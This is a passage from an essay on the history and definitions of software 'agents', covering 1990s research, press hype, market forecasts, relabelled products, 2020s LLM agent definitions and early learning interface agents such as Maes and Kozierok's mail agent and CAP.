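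Shoham explained that describing the light switch in mental terms "does not buy us anything", because we understand its mechanism well enough to explain it more simply without beliefs. He was drawing on John McCarthy, who had distinguished whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful only if it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing a belief to a light switch may be legitimate, but it is not useful in this sense.

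Wooldridge and Jennings turned this into a criterion, defining an agent as a system "whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance". Franklin and Graesser counted the thermostat as an agent, but it fails this criterion because "it closes a circuit when the room is cold" is simpler than any account of what it wants. The mail daemon and the payroll program fail for the same reason, at least for anyone who knows how they work.

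That qualification is a serious problem because, as Wooldridge and Jennings themselves say, the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of a mind. Suppose a program raises an alert for some messages and not others. A user may do best by assuming that it knows which people matter to her. Her colleague has read the code and knows that it checks the sender against a list of ten names. The simplest description that works is therefore a mental one for her but not for him. If he shows her the list, the program stops being an agent for her too, although its code hasn't changed.

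Shoham saw the same pattern in how knowledge develops. Young children say that clouds move because they are following us, and later drop the idea, much as mathematical explanations replaced theological ones in science. On this view, whether someone calls a thing an agent depends partly on how much they have yet to learn about it.

The criterion is easier to defend than this suggests, because knowing how a system works does not always make a mechanical description usable. Wooldridge and Jennings pointed out that even with a complete technical description of a computer, nobody would use it to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon. Even for an expert, then, the simplest description may be a mental one. Their example doesn't quite show this, because "clicking the icon opens the menu" mentions neither circuits nor beliefs. Dennett used a separate term, the design stance, for predicting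 behaviour from what a system is designed to do, and most ordinary software is easiest to describe in that way. The intentional criterion is most plausible for programs whose behaviour is difficult to predict from either their design or their circuits, and few of the hard cases are like that.

Wooldridge and Jennings also left a gap in their reasoning. They suggested that a system must be describable in mental terms to be an agent, and asked whether this is sufficient. Their only answer was to quote a master's thesis by Shardlow, who had searched cognitive science for what else an agent might need and concluded that if there was anything, "it admits no unified account". They then adopted the criterion anyway, which is a reasonable working decision but leaves open whether something else separates agents from other complicated systems.

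In *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, Jürgen Lind (2001) accepted the conclusion that others wanted to avoid. He proposed a "very weak notion of agency", under which anything is an agent if the designer decides to treat it as one. He rejected Shoham's reply about the light switch. Following McCarthy, he argued that simulating a program may be too slow even when programmers have all the code, and that the goals they ascribe to it are likely to match what its author intended, which helps whoever has to maintain it. Treating every part of a system as an agent also saves designers from arguing about which parts qualify, a problem he had found annoying in his own projects. These are good reasons for a team to adopt the convention, but outsiders learn nothing about a program from the label, since any other program could have received it.

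Three decades after Shoham's paper, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, reached a more general version of the problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from conditions similar to Franklin and Graesser's: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice, and it calls the set of choices a reference frame.

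An observer could draw the boundary of a thermostat in several places. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer's causal model includes. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could be said to have that goal, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. If a program always gives the same response to the same input, one observer may say that it adapts to its input and another that it follows a fixed rule.

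*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a 2026 paper, objects that this view would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information and requiring the highest class for genuine agency. The objection is too hasty, because speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet physicists can measure it definitely once they agree on a frame. Similarly, two people who agree on whether the payroll program's file of totals belongs to the environment will agree on whether there is feedback. However, Abel and colleagues lack the exact definition of a frame that physicists have. They leave that definition, and the question of how to choose a frame, to later work.

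### Objects and expert systems

Programmers in the 1990s often asked whether agents were just objects under a new name, since both hold their own data and respond to messages. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne sum up the standard answer with the slogan "Objects do it for free", whereas agents do it because they want to. When one part of a program calls an object's procedure, the procedure runs, so the caller has made the decision, but an agent decides for itself whether to carry out a request. They add that each agent has at least one thread of control, a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others, and that the standard idea of an object does not cover flexible behaviour.

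Agents and objects differ less in who decides than the slogan implies. A bank account object can check its balance and refuse a withdrawal. Shoham's airline agent refuses a boarding pass when it believes that no seats remain. Both apply a programmer's rule to data they hold. Shoham's agent does use fixed types of message, and Shoham lists constraints on how agents handle them, such as honesty and consistency, that objects don't have. But a programmer could build all of this out of objects. The distinction is real in design, where it helps programmers divide up a system, but nobody could tell an agent from an object by watching the finished program from outside.

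Expert systems are another difficult case, because researchers disagree about whether they are agents. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne exclude the medical program MYCIN, as Jennings and colleagues had, because it took in only typed answers and gave only advice. Yet Russell and Norvig list a medical diagnosis system first among their example agents. They describe its percepts (what it takes in) as symptoms, findings and the patient's answers, and its actions as questions, tests and treatments.

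So the same kind of program may or may not count as an agent, depending on whether typed answers count as sensing and whether advice counts as acting. Russell and Norvig expected readers to object that a keyboard and a screen are not a real environment. They replied that what matters is the complexity of the relationship between the program's behaviour, what it perceives and its goals, not whether the environment is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, under constant lighting and with only two possible actions, works in a real environment, but a simpler one than that of a program that searches online news for its customers.

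MYCIN even meets the feedback condition, since its questions affect the answers it receives. It less clearly meets Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent should not need anyone to supply its input or use its output, because a doctor had to do both.

### A way of looking at programs

Russell and Norvig saw no need to draw the line, since they regarded the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. They describe a clock as a "degenerate agent" that perceives nothing and whose action is to move its hands. They also count a calculator's square-root function as an agent, with keystrokes as its percepts and a displayed number as its action. A later edition of their textbook adds that viewing a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" would hardly help anyone to understand it. Shoham made the same point with his light switch, that anything can be analysed as an agent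 but the analysis is not always useful.

Autonomy comes in degrees and separates the cases better than the word "agent" does. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. In one of their examples, a clockmaker who knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date could build in a mechanism to change the time that day. The clock would be right, but the intelligence would belong to the clockmaker. They also describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

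By this standard a payroll program on a timer has very little autonomy, and neither does a thermostat, since a designer fixed its response to every temperature. A mail program that learns which messages its user opens first is more autonomous. The standard is stricter than autonomy in the weak notion, which requires no learning. A buyer can apply it by asking what the program will do differently next month because of what happens this month.

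Franklin and Graesser quoted Russell and Norvig's remark that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysis, and partly agreed with it. Franklin and Graesser judged that a group of scheduling agents that arranges one meeting and then disperses is not itself an agent, because it does not persist. But they allowed that someone could stretch the terms and argue otherwise, and wrote that the issue was what is useful in communicating, not what is true.

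### The same cases in 2025 and 2026

The question came up again in the 2020s with large language models (LLMs). An LLM is trained on huge amounts of text and, by itself, can only produce text in response to a prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how developers extend an LLM with software that offers it tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and may return the result to the model for the next step.

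The programmer Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal implies a stopping point, so the loop does not run for ever. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left that out because in some systems another model sets it.

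The AI company Anthropic uses almost the same wording. It also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance and the models only carry them out. Willison (2024), in *Building effective agents*, praised its engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang for making this distinction clearly. In agents as they define them, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise excludes fixed workflows, even when every step uses a model.

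Other definitions are much broader. *Agent Lightning* (2025) counts any software that calls an LLM at least once as an agent, including workflows. A broad definition suits the paper because it presents a method for training any kind of agent. This fits Franklin and Graesser's suspicion that people define agents to match their own examples. Weber uses "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, because she needs a name for the parts developers use to build larger systems.

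OpenAI's press material of October 2025, which Willison (2025) called vague, defines an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". IBM used nearly the same definition in the 1990s. Both are too broad, because they also cover a payroll program on a timer, which works independently on behalf of the accounts department. Franklin and Graesser's definition is also still in use. *OntoLogX* (2025), a paper on extracting information from security logs, repeats it almost word for word and then contrasts agents with scripts that follow a rigid sequence.

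None of the seven original cases contains a language model, so all of them fail the definitions that require one. For a fairer comparison, this table adds a model to some of them. The sources do not discuss these cases, so the verdicts come from applying the definitions.

| Program | *Agent Lightning*: at least one LLM call | Willison: tools in a loop towards a goal | Franklin and Graesser |
|---|---|---|---|
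| Payroll program in which an LLM writes a note for each payslip | Yes | No, the steps are fixed | No, unless earlier output returns as input |
| LLM that checks the spelling of a document once, on request | Yes | No | No |
| Mail notifier in which an LLM rates each message as urgent or not | Yes | No, it makes one judgement per message | Borderline |
| LLM that edits code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it is running |
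| Ordinary thermostat | No | No, it has no LLM | Yes |

Willison's definition gives the clearest result for anyone who can inspect the software. The test is whether a programmer fixed the next step in advance or the model chooses it after seeing the last result. Two people who read the same code should agree on this, however well either understands why the model makes its choices. The intentional criterion could not be checked this way. Even experts often find it easiest to predict a chatbot's replies in terms of what it knows and is trying to do, so a chatbot with no tools could count as an agent under that criterion but not under Willison's definition.

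Weber's comparison of 22 systems, based on vendors' documents and research papers, provides some evidence that companies now change the label when they change the design. Products sold as copilots typically work out what the user wants, pass the request to a component built for that one job, and let the user accept or undo the result. When vendors switched to the word "agent", their products had usually started to plan and carry out many steps on their own and show the user only the final result. Coding agents from four large companies all use the same design, in which the model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result in a loop, and can also hand work to other agents.

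Weber classified the systems by herself, often from only the vendor's description, and does not claim that her sample is representative. Still, this is a more definite meaning than "agent" had on most products of the 1990s. She also reports that the terminology as a whole has not converged, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that the spread of language models has made the disagreement worse. It also criticises definitions centred on LLMs for overlooking other kinds of agent that AI researchers study.

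The loop definition leaves several of the older questions unanswered. It sets no minimum degree of freedom, so a model with one tool and a limit of two steps qualifies, as does one that works for a day. It does not require the program to persist, and a coding agent that has finished its task does nothing until it is called again, just like the payroll program. It also does not require competence, though some people use "agent" to mean a competent program. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, said in October 2025 that people should think of an agent as almost like an employee or an intern. On that view, a program could become an agent simply because a better model replaced the old one in the same loop.

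Even the number of agents in a system is still a matter of choice. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that typically starts three to five others, each of which searches for part of the answer. This could be called a single agent with several parts, or a team of four to six. Franklin and Graesser had the same choice with Sumpy, which tidied a file system. It could be counted as one agent or as four, one each for wandering, compressing, backing up and going to sleep. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" is a meaningless phrase, about as informative as saying you have 11 browser tabs.

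## What did the press and industry promise, and what did they call an agent?

Most people who heard about software agents in the 1990s learned of them from films, magazines and advertisements, which tended to describe agents without defining the term. Some described a digital butler that knew its owner's habits, and others described a program that roamed a network on errands. Vendors also used the word "agent" for products that had little in common with either.

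### The butler and the errand-runner

The best-known butler appeared in *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute film that Apple made in 1987. A professor talks to an assistant on his computer screen, a man in a bow tie who reads out his messages and appointments and finds articles for a lecture. Dubberly (2024) recalls in *Making Knowledge Navigator* that he and his colleagues made the film for a speech by Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, at Educom, a conference on computing in higher education. Sculley began with Macintosh computers already used in classrooms, moved on to new university research, and closed with the film as a vision of the future.

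All the technology shown in the film was simulated. Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* lists the agent, video calls, linked databases and a network of university libraries, among other things, and says that most of these were decades away from being on sale. It also reports that while Apple was making this and similar films, Alan Kay said the main question was whether people wanted to use technology this way, not whether the technology was probable. A viewer who had not heard Kay's remark could easily have taken the film for a forecast. According to Dubberly Design Office, the films started a discussion about what computers should be like. They also encouraged a popular belief inside Apple that the company was "inventing the future".

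Magazines liked to describe agents as programs that run errands. New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994) opens on a Monday morning, less than a week before a holiday that the reader has not yet booked. The reader needs a helper that can search travel agencies' computers. It would know that the reader prefers walking to lying in the sun and which seat to book on each type of aeroplane, and it would deliver video footage of a choice of hotels.

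In a 1995 *BusinessWeek* article, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Amy Cortese described an agent that would search the network for the best deal on a 30-year mortgage and order an application form. Programmers would write it in Telescript, a language for programs that travel across a network. Cortese was fairly cautious about the timing, and thought shopping assistants were not yet a top priority because people first needed software to keep them from being overwhelmed by information. *Make way for intelligent agents*, in strategy+business, was less cautious and told managers that such programs could "magically" sort through huge amounts of data.

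Researchers described scenes like these too. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with similar ones, but added that they were not claiming such systems were imminent. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu gave an automated travel booking as an example of what agent researchers had promised.

Pattie Maes made some of the largest promises. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, she predicted that the average person would have many "alter egos" working in different places at once. She wrote that they would appear on the screen as "living" entities with facial expressions, and that almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had then. In *Wired* the same year, she said she was convinced that people would not be able to live without agents. By then she had co-founded Agents, Inc., one of the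 first companies to sell the technology.

The World Wide Web can't have started the boom in press coverage of agents, because Foner was already describing an "explosion" of coverage in May 1993. At least two dozen publications, among them the *Los Angeles Times*, had cited the work of Maes's group in the previous year or so, and a symposium on agents at MIT in October 1992 had drawn at least a thousand people. Nwana and Ndumu dated the boom in the popular computing press later, to 1994, and thought its arrival alongside the Web was no coincidence.

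The computing magazines of 1994 used the word for a wide range of things. In July the Communications of the ACM (1994), the magazine of the largest society of computer scientists, published an issue on intelligent agents. It included a conversation with Marvin Minsky and articles by Maes on agents that reduce a user's workload, by Genesereth and Ketchpel on programs that exchange messages, and by Smith, Cypher and Spohrer on KidSim, a system in which users create agents without a programming language. Some of these researchers held that a subroutine could count as an agent, while others defined the term to exclude it.

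In October *BYTE*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts and professionals, ran a long article by Andy Reinhardt called "The network with smarts". Nwana repeated its description of an IBM service that would deliver a message as fax, speech or text, depending on the device the recipient was carrying. The article also described AT&T's PersonaLink, a service that used agents to filter messages and search for information on a network.

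The *Financial Times* had covered agents that August in Vanessa Houlder's article "Special agents". Jennings and Wooldridge cite it in *Applying Agent Technology* for two systems in use. The White House received hundreds of requests by email every day, and its agents matched keywords in them with relevant mailing lists. The car rental company Hertz used a product called Commander Exception Monitor to follow prices in its industry. By leaving out trivial changes, it reduced the equivalent of 28,000 spreadsheets to something executives could easily monitor. Both were useful filters, but neither resembled the professor's assistant or the holiday helper.

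### Three forecasts from one firm

Houlder's article was also the source of the best-known market forecast. Ovum, a British market research company, had published the report *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software* in 1994. Researchers later quoted three different figures for the size of the market in 2000, all traceable to Ovum.

Wooldridge and Jennings gave a figure of $3.5 billion worldwide in their 1995 survey, citing Houlder. Nwana gave at least $3.9 billion for the United States and Europe, compared with $476 million in 1995, and said he computed both numbers from Ovum figures in a 1995 paper by Christine Guilfoyle. In 1998, Wooldridge and Jennings quoted a third figure, $2.6 billion, in *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, citing the 1994 report. *Applying Agent Technology* had already included that figure, with a chart credited to Ovum.

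| Forecast for 2000 | Area | Who quoted it | Starting figure | Growth implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | Worldwide | Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995 | None given | Unknown |
| At least $3.9 billion | US and Europe | Nwana, 1996 | $476 million in 1995 | About eightfold in five years, or 52% a year |
| $2.6 billion | "Worldwide" in the text, US and Europe on the chart | Jennings and Wooldridge, 1995; Wooldridge and Jennings, 1998 | $37 million in 1994 | About seventyfold in six years, or 103% a year |

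The growth rates come from dividing the later figure by the earlier one and taking the root for the number of years. For Nwana's figures:

(3,900 ÷ 476)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.52

The forecasts can't all describe the same market. The United States and Europe could not spend $3.9 billion on agents if the whole world spent only $3.5 billion, so Ovum must have either raised its forecast or changed how it counted. The $2.6 billion figure may be compatible with the $3.5 billion one if the chart's label is right and the smaller figure covers only the United States and Europe, since $3.5 billion would then be a plausible worldwide total.

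The starting figures are harder to reconcile, because the chart gives a total of $239 million for 1995, half of the $476 million that Nwana calculated for the same year and the same two regions. (The chart's key labels the middle set of figures 1996, which would make the gap wider.) The difference probably comes from what Ovum counted as agent software, since both estimates concern a year that was either under way or just ahead. An error of a factor of two would be more reasonable in a forecast for a market five years away.

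The chart divides "agent related revenues" among messaging, personal digital assistants, user interfaces, business desktop software, business process automation, network management and information retrieval. Messaging and information retrieval together make up $1.46 billion of the total for 2000, and business desktop software adds $440 million. Personal digital assistants, the category that sounds most like the butler, account for about $100 million at most. Ovum was therefore mostly forecasting sales connected with email, search and office programs. Jennings and Wooldridge do not explain how Ovum decided what share of, for example, an email program's revenue was related to agents.

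A forecast that counts in this way can come true through relabelling alone. If a vendor renames its mail filter an agent, the filter's revenue moves into the agent market even though nobody has built or bought anything new. The forecasts had an effect well before 2000. In *Pitfalls*, Wooldridge and Jennings described managers who read the $2.6 billion figure, wanted to follow the trend, and started agent projects without knowing what they wanted agents for. The two had helped spread such figures themselves, citing the $3.5 billion forecast in 1995 as a sign that people in industry were taking agents seriously.

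### Old software under a new name

Foner's examples of misused labels include Magnet, a Macintosh program that No Hands Software advertised as the first intelligent agent for that computer. Foner found that it was essentially a file-finder, which located files with certain characteristics and performed some operation on them. It could also synchronize files between a portable computer and a desktop machine.

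The other program was At Your Service, from Bright Star. Its advertising promised to give the Mac a "human" personality in the form of Phil, a personal assistant who talks, listens and works for you. The program spoke a greeting when the computer started, reminded the user of events entered in advance, announced new email, recommended a break from typing every few minutes, and included a screen saver. Foner noted that an expensive Apple promotional film had also named its agent Phil, and called this "a suspicious similarity". He probably meant *Knowledge Navigator*, although he gave the film's length as ten minutes.

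Without Phil, the product was an alarm clock, a mail-notification daemon and a screen saver. Foner's main criticism of commercial agents was that vendors gave a program a human manner and then concluded that it must be an agent because it seemed human. They left out the discourse with the user that he thought an agent needed. Nwana agreed and called the vendors' reasoning circular.

Foner wrote that "most" commercial agents relied on a human manner, but he named too few products to show this. The charge fits At Your Service very well. It fits Magnet less well, because the Magnet advertising he quoted described the program as intelligent but didn't give it a personality.

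Some journalists also described programs as if they were people. In March 1993 Michael Schrage wrote in the *Boston Globe* about a program that arranges its owner's meetings. He suggested that it might have to "lie" to another person's program about a nonexistent appointment to get out of a proposed time. He called this a new dimension in deception. Foner objected that people already used answering machines to avoid callers, and that Schrage never explained what was new.

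Maes wrote in *Scientific American* that commercial agents "barely justify the name" because they typically just followed rules the user had specified. In her example, an executive writes a rule that forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. The usefulness of such an agent depends on its owner's initiative and programming ability. A program with more knowledge might infer that the assistant keeps the executive's diary and therefore ought to see the message. A program that learns might detect that the executive keeps forwarding these messages and offer to take over. Maes's own group built programs that learned, so she had a professional interest in the contrast, but her description of mail rules is accurate.

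Nwana collected further examples from other writers. A 1995 paper by King counted print monitors, which watch printing jobs, and fax redial, which calls again when the line is busy, as agents, though King admitted they were simple ones. The paper also named search, report, testing, packaging and help agents, among others. Nwana accepted this as metaphor in an article about the future, but he worried that it encouraged people to call almost anything an agent. He had already heard disk compressors called "compression agents" and operating systems called "system agents". Wayner and Joch joked in *BYTE* in 1995 that some company would soon advertise its computer switches as "empowerment agents".

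By 1998, according to Wooldridge and Jennings, people were commonly calling a web page an agent if it did any processing behind the scenes, and calling ordinary distributed systems multi-agent systems. They predicted that buyers would be disappointed to receive conventional software, and that programmers would come to see "agent" as a meaningless management buzzword.

Among these examples, Magnet and At Your Service were products on sale, the print monitor was one author's classification, the empowerment agent was a joke, and Foner's often-quoted scheduled batch job was a sarcastic comparison. Nobody in the 1990s seems to have counted how many products sold as agents were relabelled, so the complaints show that the practice existed and annoyed specialists, but not how common it was.

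Researchers also used the word loosely. Jennings and Wooldridge cited Microsoft's TipWizard, which advised users of the Excel spreadsheet, as an example of a relatively simple agent. At the MIT symposium in 1992, Irene Greif of the software company Lotus presented a version of the 1-2-3 spreadsheet that several people could work on together. Foner called it respectable technology but thought she had to work hard to make it look like an agent. In 1994 Greif predicted that agents would enter everyday products gradually, starting with simple technologies already present in word processors and spreadsheets. Nwana cited her view and preferred it to the revolution that the press and Ovum's figures suggested.

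### Warnings from inside

People outside research also had doubts about agents, although Nwana wrote in 1996 that the only discordant voices came from those doing the real research. His own paper quotes a warning from Guilfoyle, whose figures he had used for the largest of the three forecasts, that the products might let customers down. She noted that the press wrote of agents "handling half the work", when in reality they applied if-then rules to decide where a message should go. She still expected agents to affect most new IT development within ten years. Wayner and Joch were writing for a magazine that had promoted agents the year before.

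The journalist David Bennahum also had doubts. In a 1994 *Economist* article, excerpted by Elon University, he noted that General Magic called its agents intelligent and remarked that "anything in the computer world called intelligent is by definition not". He added that an agent that runs on other people's computers looks disconcertingly like a virus.

Critics sometimes oversold agents too. Nwana asked for more modest claims, but in the same paper he wrote that any information-based organisation that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Maes predicted a social revolution in the same article in which she called the agents on the market barely worthy of the name. Both were criticising the products of the day and were hopeful about later ones.

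### What people expected and what the definitions required

The public picture of an agent had three main elements: intelligence, the ability to move around a network, and the ability to take over a task. A later Ovum study by Guilfoyle described agents similarly. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, it gave them four basic characteristics: autonomy, intelligence, mobility and communication. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency shares only autonomy and communication with that list. They put mobility among other attributes sometimes discussed and did not require any particular level of intelligence.

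The table compares the public picture with the weak notion and with Maes's rule for forwarding mail.

| Feature | Butler or errand-runner | Weak notion of agency | Mail-forwarding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without a command for each action | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Responds to events in good time | Yes | Required | Yes, to new mail |
| Takes the initiative | Yes | Required | No, the user does |
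| Communicates with other agents | Sometimes | Required | No |
| Understands what its owner wants | Yes | Not required | No |
| Moves around a network | Often | Optional | No |
| Takes over a whole task for someone | Yes | Not required | No, only one step |

The mail rule meets neither standard, and critics could fairly call it mislabelled. But a program could meet every requirement of the weak notion and still disappoint a buyer who expected the butler. One might, for example, monitor the temperature in one room of an office building, negotiate with similar programs for a share of the cooling, and start to cool the room before a meeting begins. Such a program is autonomous, reactive, pro-active and social, but it is fixed in one place, has no information about anyone's holidays, and could not book a flight.

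Dishonest labelling was therefore only part of the problem for buyers. Even a careful vendor who used the word as researchers did would be promising much less than most customers thought. Foner blamed the word's loose meaning for its misuse, and feared that agents would go through the same "hype, crash, and burn" as artificial intelligence had.

### "Agent washing"

The complaint returned in the 2020s under a new name. In June 2025 the market research company Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of "agent washing", which it defined as rebranding existing products, such as AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, "without substantial agentic capabilities". Robotic process automation is software that, much like a scheduled batch job, repeats routine office steps, such as copying figures from one form to another, usually by following a fixed script.

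Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors offering "agentic AI" were real. The 1990s lacked this kind of count, but Gartner's announcement doesn't explain how the company made it. It doesn't list the vendors, give an exact total or define when a capability is substantial. The count depends heavily on that definition, because many of the automation products would qualify as agents under a broad one, such as software that works independently on a user's behalf, but not under Willison's, which requires a model that uses tools in a loop.

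The announcement also reports a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025. The poll asked about the attendees' own organisations, so it doesn't show how many vendors are real. In it, 19% said their organisation had made significant investments in agentic AI, 42% said it had made conservative ones and 8% said it had made none, while the rest were waiting or unsure. Gartner also blamed the limits of the AI models of the time, a judgement that becomes outdated much faster than a complaint about labels.

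Like Guilfoyle, Gartner both warned about the hype and forecast rapid growth. It predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, but also that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. Two months later, it forecast that 40% of business applications would include "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Agentic AI and task-specific agents may not be the same thing, and as with Ovum's figures, the size of the market depends on which is counted.

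A Gartner survey of 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025 shows how much this choice can matter. Some 75% said that their organisations were testing, introducing or already using "some form of" AI agent. Only 15% were considering, testing or introducing fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight. Most of what these organisations called agents therefore worked under supervision. These can still be real agents, since an agent can choose its own steps and have a person check the result, but they are less independent than the butler.

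In October 2025 Gartner reported that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were testing or using agents said that vendors' products fell short of the business performance they had been promised. Relabelling other products as agents can't explain all of this disappointment. Half of the leaders surveyed said that their own organisations lacked the technology and data that agents need, and even a genuine agent would struggle there.

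## What could the personal and information agents of the 1990s do?

The best-documented personal and information agents each did one narrow job, such as sorting a user's mail, predicting which bands someone would like, or comparing prices at a dozen online stores. Their designers explained in detail how the programs worked but tested them much less consistently. One service had 2,000 users, and one article offered only examples.

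### Agents that learned by watching

Maes objected that commercial mail agents required users to write the rules themselves. She and her student Robyn Kozierok worked on an agent that would need no rules. In *Learning Interface Agents*, Maes and Kozierok (1993) also rejected the usual alternative, in which an expert builds in a large body of knowledge about the application and its users. Building in this knowledge takes a lot of work, most of which is useless for the next application, and the knowledge doesn't change when the user's habits do.

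Their agent starts with very little knowledge and watches its user. They expected this to work only if each user's behaviour is repetitive and different users repeat different things. If everyone filed their mail the same way, a programmer could simply build that in.

Each time the user acts, the agent stores the situation and the action. For email, a situation is a list of features, such as the sender, the recipients, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent computes its distance from every stored situation by adding up the differences between their features. Features that have predicted the user's actions well count for more. If someone files nearly everything from one mailing list in the same folder, the agent gives the name of that list a large weight.

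The agent then looks at the closest few situations, for example the closest five, and gives each possible action a score:

score = Σ 1/d

The sum runs over the close situations in which the user took that action, and d is the distance to each. The action with the highest score becomes the prediction. The agent also computes its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × n/N

d₁ is the distance to the closest situation with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of close situations with that action. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding values for all other actions. N is the number of situations considered, and n is how many of them lie within a fixed maximum distance. A negative result counts as zero. Confidence is high when the closest situations have the same action, and low when their actions differ or when the agent has seen few similar situations.

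The user sets two confidence thresholds for each action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can inspect. A user can therefore demand more confidence before the agent deletes a message than before it files one.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The agent considers five past messages, the maximum distance is 12, and the thresholds for filing are 0.5 and 0.9.

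| New message | Closest past messages | Confidence in filing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly travel bulletin | Filed at distances 1, 2, 2 and 4; deleted at 5 | 0.95 | Files it |
| Offer from a travel agency | Filed at 2, 4 and 4; deleted at 3 and 3 | 0.56 | Suggests filing it |
| Question from a stranger | Filed at 2; deleted at 4, 20, 20 and 20 | 0.20 | Nothing |

For the bulletin, filing scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25 and deleting scores 0.2. The confidence is (1 − (1/4) ÷ (5/1)) × 5/5 = 0.95. For the stranger's question, only two of the five past messages are close enough to count, which cuts the confidence to two fifths of what it would otherwise be.

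The agent stores past examples instead of general rules drawn from them, so it can explain a suggestion by showing the user similar cases. The user can also train it deliberately, for instance by making up a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it into a folder. Maes and Kozierok thought that if an agent's abilities grew gradually, people would have time to understand how it made decisions and to start trusting it.

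The published tests used simulated users. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, invented a research group with a professor, her director and six students, and gave each person a timetable and preferences, mostly modelled on real ones. They then wrote several months of meeting invitations and each person's replies. Seven agents tried to predict the replies from 32 features of each situation. The first five predictions were essentially random, but errors then became much rarer. Confidence rose for correct predictions and stayed low for wrong ones, as it must for the two thresholds to be useful.

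The agents could also negotiate. To find a time for a meeting, one agent collected everyone's free slots and asked the other agents to rate them. It then computed the convenience of each slot as

convenience = Σ (person's rating of the slot × person's importance)

where a person's importance was the sum of the ratings that the participants had given them. Twice during the experiment the agents had to find a time for the whole group. One result suited everybody. The other was less convenient for two people, but a check by hand confirmed that nothing better was available.

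These results are good, but the test was easier than real use because the researchers had written the replies to fit the preferences they had assigned, and real people are less consistent. Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to learn from real users, and by 1993 they were testing the calendar agent in their own office. MIT News (1995) described a mail agent called Maxims, which worked with the popular email program Eudora, and a news filter called NewT. In the *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, Maes said she expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years.

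### A calendar assistant with real users

Researchers led by Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University had a calendar program in everyday use before Kozierok and Maes ran their simulation. A secretary started using the program, CAP (Calendar Apprentice), in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. CAP predicted the details of each meeting, such as its place, length and day of the week, and the user could accept or change its suggestions.

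CAP learned with two competing methods, a neural network and a decision tree, which is a series of questions that ends in a prediction. Each path through the tree can be written as a rule. An invented example is "a meeting with one graduate student lasts an hour." People can read and check rules like this more easily than a list of past meetings, but Maes and Kozierok argued that turning examples into rules loses detail. They also pointed out that their own agent could estimate how reliable each suggestion was and use that to decide whether to make it.

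By 1994 CAP had been used for about five user-years and had learned several thousand rules. Kozierok and Maes wrote that, according to CAP's developers, learning assistants often did better than hand-coded ones. But Mitchell and his colleagues admitted that they had not yet shown that CAP reduced anyone's workload. A correct suggestion saves the secretary only a few keystrokes, while a wrong one takes time to notice and fix, so an assistant can predict fairly well without saving any time.

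This kind of program also had difficulty at universities, where timetables change every term and last month's meetings may be a poor guide to next month's. Kozierok and Maes wanted users to be able to tell the agent when their recent behaviour was about to become less relevant.

### Ringo

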